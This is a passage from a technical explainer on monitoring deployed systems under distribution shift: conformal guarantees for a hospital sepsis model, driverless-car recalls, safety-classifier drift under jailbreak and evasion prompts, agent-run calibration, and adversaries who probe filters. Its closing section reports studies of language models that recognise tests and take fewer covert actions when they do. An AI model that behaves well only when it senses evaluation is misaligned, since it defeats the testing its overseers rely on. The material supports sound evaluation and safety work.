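- **Prioritise.** The doctors could start with the patients who have the most to lose from a delay. A patient with a sepsis probability of 0.58 should probably come before one at 0.42, although the model is equally uncertain about both. The other 110 patients need a safe default, such as another check of their vital signs within the hour. If the hospital released the model's answers for them instead, and 45% were wrong as in the reference data, there would be about 50 more wrong answers a day.
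- **Stop using the model.** All 1,000 patients would return to the screening procedure that the hospital used before. This is safe only if the hospital still has the staff and training to run that procedure.
- **Accept a stated higher risk.** The hospital could lower the threshold until only 40 patients a day need a review. It can do this immediately because it needs only the confidence scores, but it needs outcomes to state the new risk. If 12 of 300 randomly chosen recent patients received wrong answers, the hospital could be 95% confident that the rate was below 6.5%. If finding those outcomes requires doctors to read notes, it takes time away from the backlog.

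The hospital should choose between these options before launch and set the number of abstentions that triggers the chosen one. It can count abstentions without waiting for patient outcomes. If the model normally abstains for 20 patients a day and the cases are independent, a day with more than 40 abstentions would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 days.

A capacity of 40 reviews also means the model must answer for at least 96% of patients. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for guaranteeing both such a minimum and a limit on the error rate among answered cases. The method either certifies both or issues no certificate. Under covariate shift, it uses labelled cases from the old population to check the error rate and unlabelled cases from the new one to check the share answered.

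In a test of 1,024 simulated settings, the method certified 583 when given the true density ratio but only eight when it had to estimate the ratio. The test found no violations among the certified settings. On a real shift between two collections of reading-comprehension questions, SQuAD and NewsQA, the method issued no certificate. Hospitals don't know their density ratios exactly, so ours should expect the same result. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) also certifies both quantities but doesn't claim that its guarantee holds under a shift.

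### Driverless cars and the safe stop

A driverless car may have only seconds to use its fallback. Three recalls in 2026, described in reports that manufacturers filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), show how this can go wrong. The manufacturers left the field for the defect's cause blank and didn't say how often their cars handled similar situations correctly, so the reports can't be used to calculate an error rate.

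Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles after one of its cars drove into a flooded road on April 20. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the empty car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and continued. The flood swept the car away, but nobody was hurt (The Washington Times, 2026). A better detector would not have solved this problem, because the car detected the danger but its fallback was to slow down when it needed to stop before the water.

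Waymo's second recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs they had failed to recognise. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' response to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. They had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

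Zoox recalled its 105 vehicles because they might not detect heavy smoke. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes an empty car that entered a fire scene on June 20. Smoke obscured the scene, and no cones marked it. The car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped inside the scene, then reversed out with guidance from a remote worker. Zoox found no injuries and no other event of this kind in its records.

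Stopping was not a safe fallback in the Zoox case, because a stationary car can block firefighters. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the top US road-safety official had warned a week earlier of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers. Stopping suddenly can also cause a collision. Zoox filed a recall in 2025 because its cars sometimes braked unnecessarily hard, raising the risk of rear-end collisions, according to an NHTSA document on an earlier investigation. The right fallback therefore depends on where the car is, such as in a freeway lane, and how early it recognises the problem, such as well before it reaches a flood.

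Both companies also reduced the need for a fallback by keeping cars away from difficult conditions. On the day of the flood, Waymo used weather restrictions and map changes to exclude times and places where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. Zoox strengthened its measures for avoiding active fires until its software update was ready. This is abstention for a whole area instead of a single decision. The measures shrank what Dietterich calls the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system should work. They don't require a car to recognise the hazard, but they fail when a hazard appears somewhere unexpected.

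Remote workers, like the hospital's doctors, have limited capacity. Waymo's remedy for construction zones allows for more remote assistance, but cars that run the same software can fail together. Five of the Phoenix events happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. In Wuhan, China, a system malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the middle of the road, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. A company that plans for one stranded car at a time could quickly run out of remote workers.

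Some fallbacks don't require a person. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate safety system on each car that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block an unsafe one. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't include failure rates for the system. Such a check also needs correct information about the road, so it may not help if the car has failed to recognise a closed lane.

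A fleet can have these failures and still have a good average safety record. Engadget cites a report by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that Waymo's cars had about 65% fewer crashes than human drivers. But crash statistics don't include cases where a car blocks a fire engine without hitting anything. An opinion article in Streetsblog proposes federal standards that would require manufacturers to demonstrate what their cars do when confidence drops, and to define what remote workers may authorise.

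## Monitoring language models and agents

The sepsis model returns a single number, and the hospital eventually learns whether the patient had sepsis. Suppose the hospital also introduces an assistant based on a language model. It answers doctors' questions in text and can act as an agent, carrying out a series of actions such as finding a patient's record, fetching laboratory results and ordering a test. The same statistical methods apply, but their assumptions are harder to meet.

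An answer about a drug might contain ten claims, nine of them true. The hospital has to decide whether that counts as an error. A pharmacist also has to check the claims, because no later event will show whether they were right, as the onset of sepsis does for a sepsis prediction.

The inputs are also harder to compare, because embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers and two samples of texts nearly always differ in some combination of them. An agent's steps depend on each other, so if it opens the wrong patient's record, everything it does afterwards may be wrong. Finally, unlike a patient's blood pressure, users' requests can change in response to the model's threshold, for example when a user rewords a request that the assistant has refused.

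### A shift study of safety classifiers

Many developers use a safety classifier to score how likely each prompt is to be harmful. They rarely learn quickly which scores were wrong, but they can monitor the distribution of the scores. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Jun Wen Leong, 2026) tests such a monitor on four classifiers and five kinds of shift, using two window lengths and 20 random repetitions of each combination, for a total of 800 runs.

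Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a shifted collection, such as reworded harmful prompts or public jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety rules). The monitor used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200. Leong set the alarm threshold using 50 streams that had no shift.

A detection counted only if the alarm came after the shift and a matching stream without a shift raised no alarm. Detection succeeded in 694 cells (86.8%). The average delay was 39.7 prompts with the shorter window and 45.6 with the longer one. Every shifted stream eventually caused an alarm, so the other 106 cells failed because an alarm came before the shift or on the matching stream.

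The detection delay depended on the combination of classifier and shift. For reworded prompts, it averaged 28 prompts with a small classifier, DeBERTa, and 70 with a much larger one, Llama Guard 3. For prompts altered to evade a classifier, the delay was shorter with Llama Guard than with DeBERTa. A developer therefore can't assume that a delay measured on one classifier applies to another.

These shifts were constructed and unusually abrupt. The streams switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so the monitor may have detected the change in the share of harmful prompts. The study doesn't show that it would detect a loss of accuracy. In a simulation where only some prompts shifted, the same kind of monitor reached 80% detection only when at least 20% of prompts had shifted. A CUSUM monitor reached 80% detection when 4% had shifted, but took about 930 prompts.

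False alarms were also more common on varied traffic. Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including programming, creative writing and longer conversations. For DeBERTa, the only classifier in this test, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Different kinds of harmless prompt have slightly different scores, so the developer has to set the threshold using traffic as varied as the real traffic.

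Leong also tried a betting monitor that starts a new process with every prompt and keeps the latest 50. It raised false alarms on at most 1% of streams without separate tuning for each classifier, but when 20% of prompts shifted gradually, it detected only 13% of the changes in Llama Guard's scores, while the window test detected 97%. Its nominal false-alarm limit covers only 50 prompts, because a longer stream starts more processes than the limit allows for.

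A classifier can also stop working without an error message. When Leong used three reasoning models as safety classifiers and limited each response to 16 tokens (word fragments), none returned a valid score in 100 attempts. Software that replaces an empty response with a default score would hide this failure.

### When the weights collapse

After an alarm, a developer might try weighted conformal prediction, which trains a classifier to distinguish new inputs from reference inputs and uses its predictions to weight the reference inputs. Leong found that the weights collapsed to a single value for three of the four safety classifiers. The embeddings from these three contain between 768 and 4,096 numbers per prompt, and a linear classifier with that many inputs could separate the 300 reference prompts from the new ones perfectly. It therefore gave every reference prompt almost no chance of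 being new. Leong had restricted the weights to between 0.1 and 10, so they all ended up at 0.1, and equal weights barely change the threshold.

The effective sample size doesn't reveal this problem, because 300 equal weights give the highest possible value, 300, which would normally be a good sign. The developer should also count how many weights are at their lower limit.

A classifier can separate old prompts from new ones even when the distribution of prompts hasn't changed. Leong randomly split one set of harmless prompts into 300 "old" and 200 "new" ones. A classifier using 768-number embeddings was 94% accurate on the prompts it had trained on, but its AUROC on held-out prompts was 0.53, close to chance. When each embedding has more numbers than there are prompts, a classifier can find a boundary between almost any two groups. Testing it on held-out prompts shows whether the boundary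 reflects a real difference between the groups.

Leong then reduced the embeddings to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. On the jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for another large classifier, ShieldGemma, against a target of 90%. With 128 numbers, the weights collapsed again for both classifiers. Even with 32 numbers, Llama Guard's effective sample size was about 20, which implies a standard deviation of coverage of more than 6 percentage points.

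The gains in coverage are weak evidence that reweighting works here. Leong measured them on only one kind of shift, where every reference prompt was harmless and every new one was labelled harmful. Reweighting harmless prompts gives no information about how a classifier scores harmful ones, so even perfect weights would not have given a guarantee. The collapse doesn't depend on the labels, because the weights come only from the embeddings.

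### Factuality guarantees when the questions change

For open-ended answers, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, replaced the prediction set with a shortened answer. Their method splits an answer into claims, scores each for factuality and removes those that score too low.

Suppose a reference answer from the hospital's assistant contains five claims, with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. A pharmacist finds that the last two are false. The answer's nonconformity score is 0.60, the lowest threshold that removes both. With 99 reference answers and a 90% target, the hospital uses the 90th smallest nonconformity score, say 0.75, as its threshold and keeps only claims that score above it. If the questions are exchangeable, a new answer shortened this way has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claim. An empty answer also meets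 this guarantee, so the hospital has to report the share of claims it keeps.

Mohri and Hashimoto warn that a drastic change in the inputs could break the guarantee. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) extends the guarantee to chosen groups of questions and to covariate shifts that reweight the questions by functions the developer chose in advance.

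*CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the shift as questions arrive. It can't use adaptive conformal inference, because nobody checks most of the answers. CoFact keeps several estimates of the density ratio, with lifetimes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more questions. Short-lived estimates react quickly and long-lived ones are steadier, so CoFact combines them according to past performance. It then reweights the reference answers and computes a new threshold for every question.

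The table shows results for 2,000 questions whose mixture gradually changed. The target was for 90% of answers to contain no false claims.

| Method | Medical answers without a false claim | Medical claims kept | Biographies without a false claim | Biographical claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal | 81.1% | 91.2% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Guarantee for chosen groups | 94.0% | 38.9% | 72.4% | 91.0% |
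| CoFact | 89.5% | 71.5% | 89.6% | 74.8% |

CoFact reduced the gap to the target from 8.9 to 0.5 percentage points on the medical questions, but it removed more than a quarter of the claims. On the biographies, the gap was only 1.6 points to begin with. Results were similar for three other simulated patterns of change. Hu and colleagues also tested real prompts in time order, using the earlier half as reference data. CoFact fell short of the target for the first 50 prompts and came close to it after about 150, while the standard method stayed below it.

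The theory limits the gap between the average error rate and its target. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the limit is

max((V/T)^(2/3), 1/√T) + 1/√n,

where T is the number of questions, n is the number of reference answers and V is the total change in the distribution of questions. If the distribution keeps changing by an average of 0.001 per question, the first term stays at 0.01 however long the system runs. The limit therefore shrinks to zero only if the change slows down and the reference set grows.

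The proof assumes covariate shift, a true density ratio of a form that CoFact can estimate, and estimated weights that don't shrink towards zero across the reference data. Hu and colleagues call the last condition mild, but it fails under the kind of collapse that Leong found for three of four safety classifiers. CoFact uses a different estimator, so it may avoid this collapse, but a developer should check.

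*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite problem, in which the new question's own weight is so large that its prediction set contains every answer. The method replaces that weight with the largest weight of any reference question. With an effective sample size of 100, the new question's unknown score then gets between 1% and 9.1% of the total weight, below the 10% that would force every answer into the set at a 90% target.

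The experiments tested the method with 16 language models on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions. Each experiment used one of 17 subjects as reference data and another as test data, which gave 272 ordered pairs. For several models, standard conformal prediction had less than 90% coverage on more than half of the pairs. The new method raised median coverage for all 16 models and helped most where coverage had been lowest. Its prediction sets were modestly larger.

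Replacing the weight also removes the exact guarantee. As with weights chosen in advance, coverage can fall below the target by an amount the developer can't measure without new answers. The method also needs a batch of new questions before it can set a threshold, whereas CoFact handles questions one at a time.

### When the developer replaces the model

Developers also cause shifts by changing their own systems. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, studied a service that retrieves documents and returns a set of possible answers from a fixed list. After they replaced the language model with a weaker one, the miss rate was 15.4% when they calibrated with the old model's scores, above the 10% target, and 8.9% when they calibrated on fresh questions.

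The method requires the developer to choose each new configuration before drawing fresh labelled questions for it. Each set of questions gives an upper limit on the miss rate. All the limits share one allowed probability of error, because otherwise the chance of at least one wrong limit would grow with every upgrade. A single betting process then monitors misses across all upgrades without resetting.

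However, small sets of questions make the monitor lenient. With 100 questions, the upper limit in the model replacement was 17.5%. The monitor tests whether the rate exceeds that limit, so a rate of 15.4% is not grounds for an alarm, even though the target is 10%.

### Calibrating an agent's whole run

An agent may fail before it writes its final answer. Suppose the hospital's assistant completes 1,000 runs. In 20, the final answer is visibly wrong, and in another 60, the assistant used the wrong patient's record but gave a plausible answer. A check of final answers finds a failure rate of 2%, while the true rate is 8%. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) shows that controlling visible errors doesn't limit these hidden failures unless the score used to accept an answer also reflects them.

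Opoku and Banahene treat a whole run, or trajectory, as one reference case, rather than each step, because the steps within a run are not exchangeable. The fifth step depends on the first four, and a later step may happen only because an earlier one failed. With their approach, steps can depend on each other in any way, as long as complete runs are exchangeable.

They give each step a risk score S between 0 and 1 and combine the scores into

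1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…(1 − S_T).

Three steps with scores of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 have a combined score of 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.316. The system accepts the agent's answer if the combined score is below a threshold, which conformal risk control sets from past runs. Otherwise it abstains, retrieves again or asks a person. Long runs are more likely to exceed the threshold under this formula, since 100 steps with a score of 0.01 each have a combined score of 0.63.

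The drawback is that each run supplies only one reference case, regardless of its length. To get 1,000 cases from ten-step runs, the hospital has to check 10,000 steps, which takes about 830 hours at five minutes per step. It may have to repeat the work when a developer changes the model, a tool or the document collection.

Drift makes the requirement larger. Opoku and Banahene give more weight to past runs that resemble the current ones, and subtract a margin of

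√(log(m/δ) / (2 × effective sample size))

from the risk limit, where m is the number of candidate thresholds and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With 20 thresholds, 95% confidence and an 8% limit, the margin uses up the whole limit unless the effective sample size is about 470 runs. The guarantee also adds an unknown term for the remaining difference between past and current runs.

The paper's most realistic test used an agent that retrieved public text passages and sometimes called a counting tool. After retrieval became harder and tool tasks more frequent, a rule based only on final answers had a risk of 35.5%, against a limit of 8%. The full method reduced this to 5.5% but intervened on 86% of the tasks. The paper defines risk as the share of all runs that the system accepts and that fail, so about 40% of the runs accepted by the full method still failed.

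A rule that scored whole runs but didn't adapt to drift had a risk of 22.9%, so changing the unit of calibration was not enough by itself. The test had an effective sample size of about 321 and used deterministic tools and no paid language-model service, so it gives little evidence of how well the method would work with a commercial agent.

Opoku and Banahene add a betting alarm that can stop a run before its final answer. This matters most for actions that can't be undone, such as ordering a drug, because a mistake has to be caught before the assistant acts. The alarm's guarantee requires each bet to be fair given all the earlier steps, and a threshold calibrated on completed runs doesn't ensure this.

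### Opponents who choose the inputs

An attacker can search for inputs that the system handles badly. The long-run error bound of adaptive conformal inference still holds, because it applies to any sequence of inputs, but it doesn't prevent the attacker from choosing which cases go wrong. Suppose a filter may make errors on 10% of requests in the long run, and 50 of 1,000 requests come from an attacker. If the filter is wrong about all 50 and right about the rest, its error rate is 5%, which is within the bound even though every attack succeeds.

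Guarantees about the next case generally fail against an opponent, because an input chosen for its low score is not exchangeable with the reference data. Reweighting can't fix this, since the opponent can change tactics as soon as the developer has estimated the weights. Even an unskilled opponent can often succeed by trying repeatedly. If a filter misses 1% of harmful requests, an opponent who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

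A betting test on losses keeps its false-alarm guarantee if the expected loss at each step, given all earlier steps, is within the limit. The guarantee can therefore hold even when users adapt. Monitors of scores are easier to defeat. Leong found that monitoring a classifier's scores usually missed inputs designed to evade that classifier, while a second classifier detected many but not all of them.

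Random reviews still give an unbiased estimate of the average error rate if the hospital chooses which requests to review after they arrive, because an opponent then can't behave well only in the reviewed ones. However, the reviews may miss a rare but serious case.

### When a model recognises a test

Like the world, the developer or the user, a language model can cause a shift, if it behaves differently during tests. Suppose the hospital's assistant fails in 0.1% of runs when it recognises a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of 1,000 tests, the hospital should expect about 11 failures, or 1.1%. Conformal risk control would accept this result under a 2% limit. But in real use, with no signs of a test, the assistant fails in 5% of runs. More tests of the same kind would make the 1.1% estimate more precise but bring it no closer to 5%.

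*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether language models could tell evaluations from real use. The best model had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. An AUROC of 0.83 requires a total variation distance of at least 0.42 between the two kinds of transcript. If a developer used such tests as reference data for a 95% coverage guarantee, the general bound for shifted data would guarantee no more than about 12% coverage.

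A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently, but *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found evidence of a causal effect. Models were less likely to take covert actions, such as hiding information from users, when their reasoning showed awareness of a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is increasingly common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Neither source shows how large the effect would be for a particular assistant.

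If the signs of a test are part of the input, this is formally a covariate shift, and the hospital could give more weight to tests without those signs. But it would have to know which signs the model responds to. If every test contains such a sign, reweighting the tests can't show how the model behaves without it. If the embedding leaves the signs out, the change looks like concept shift, because apparently identical inputs lead to different behaviour.

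The hospital can make its tests resemble real work more closely, but it can't prove that no difference remains. It can avoid this problem by collecting reference data from real use, choosing completed runs at random for review so that the assistant can't tell from anything in a run whether that run will be reviewed. These data don't exist before launch, so a person should approve the assistant's consequential actions until the hospital has reviewed enough runs. If the assistant can tell that a person is approving its actions, runs from this period may not represent its behaviour once the approvals stop.
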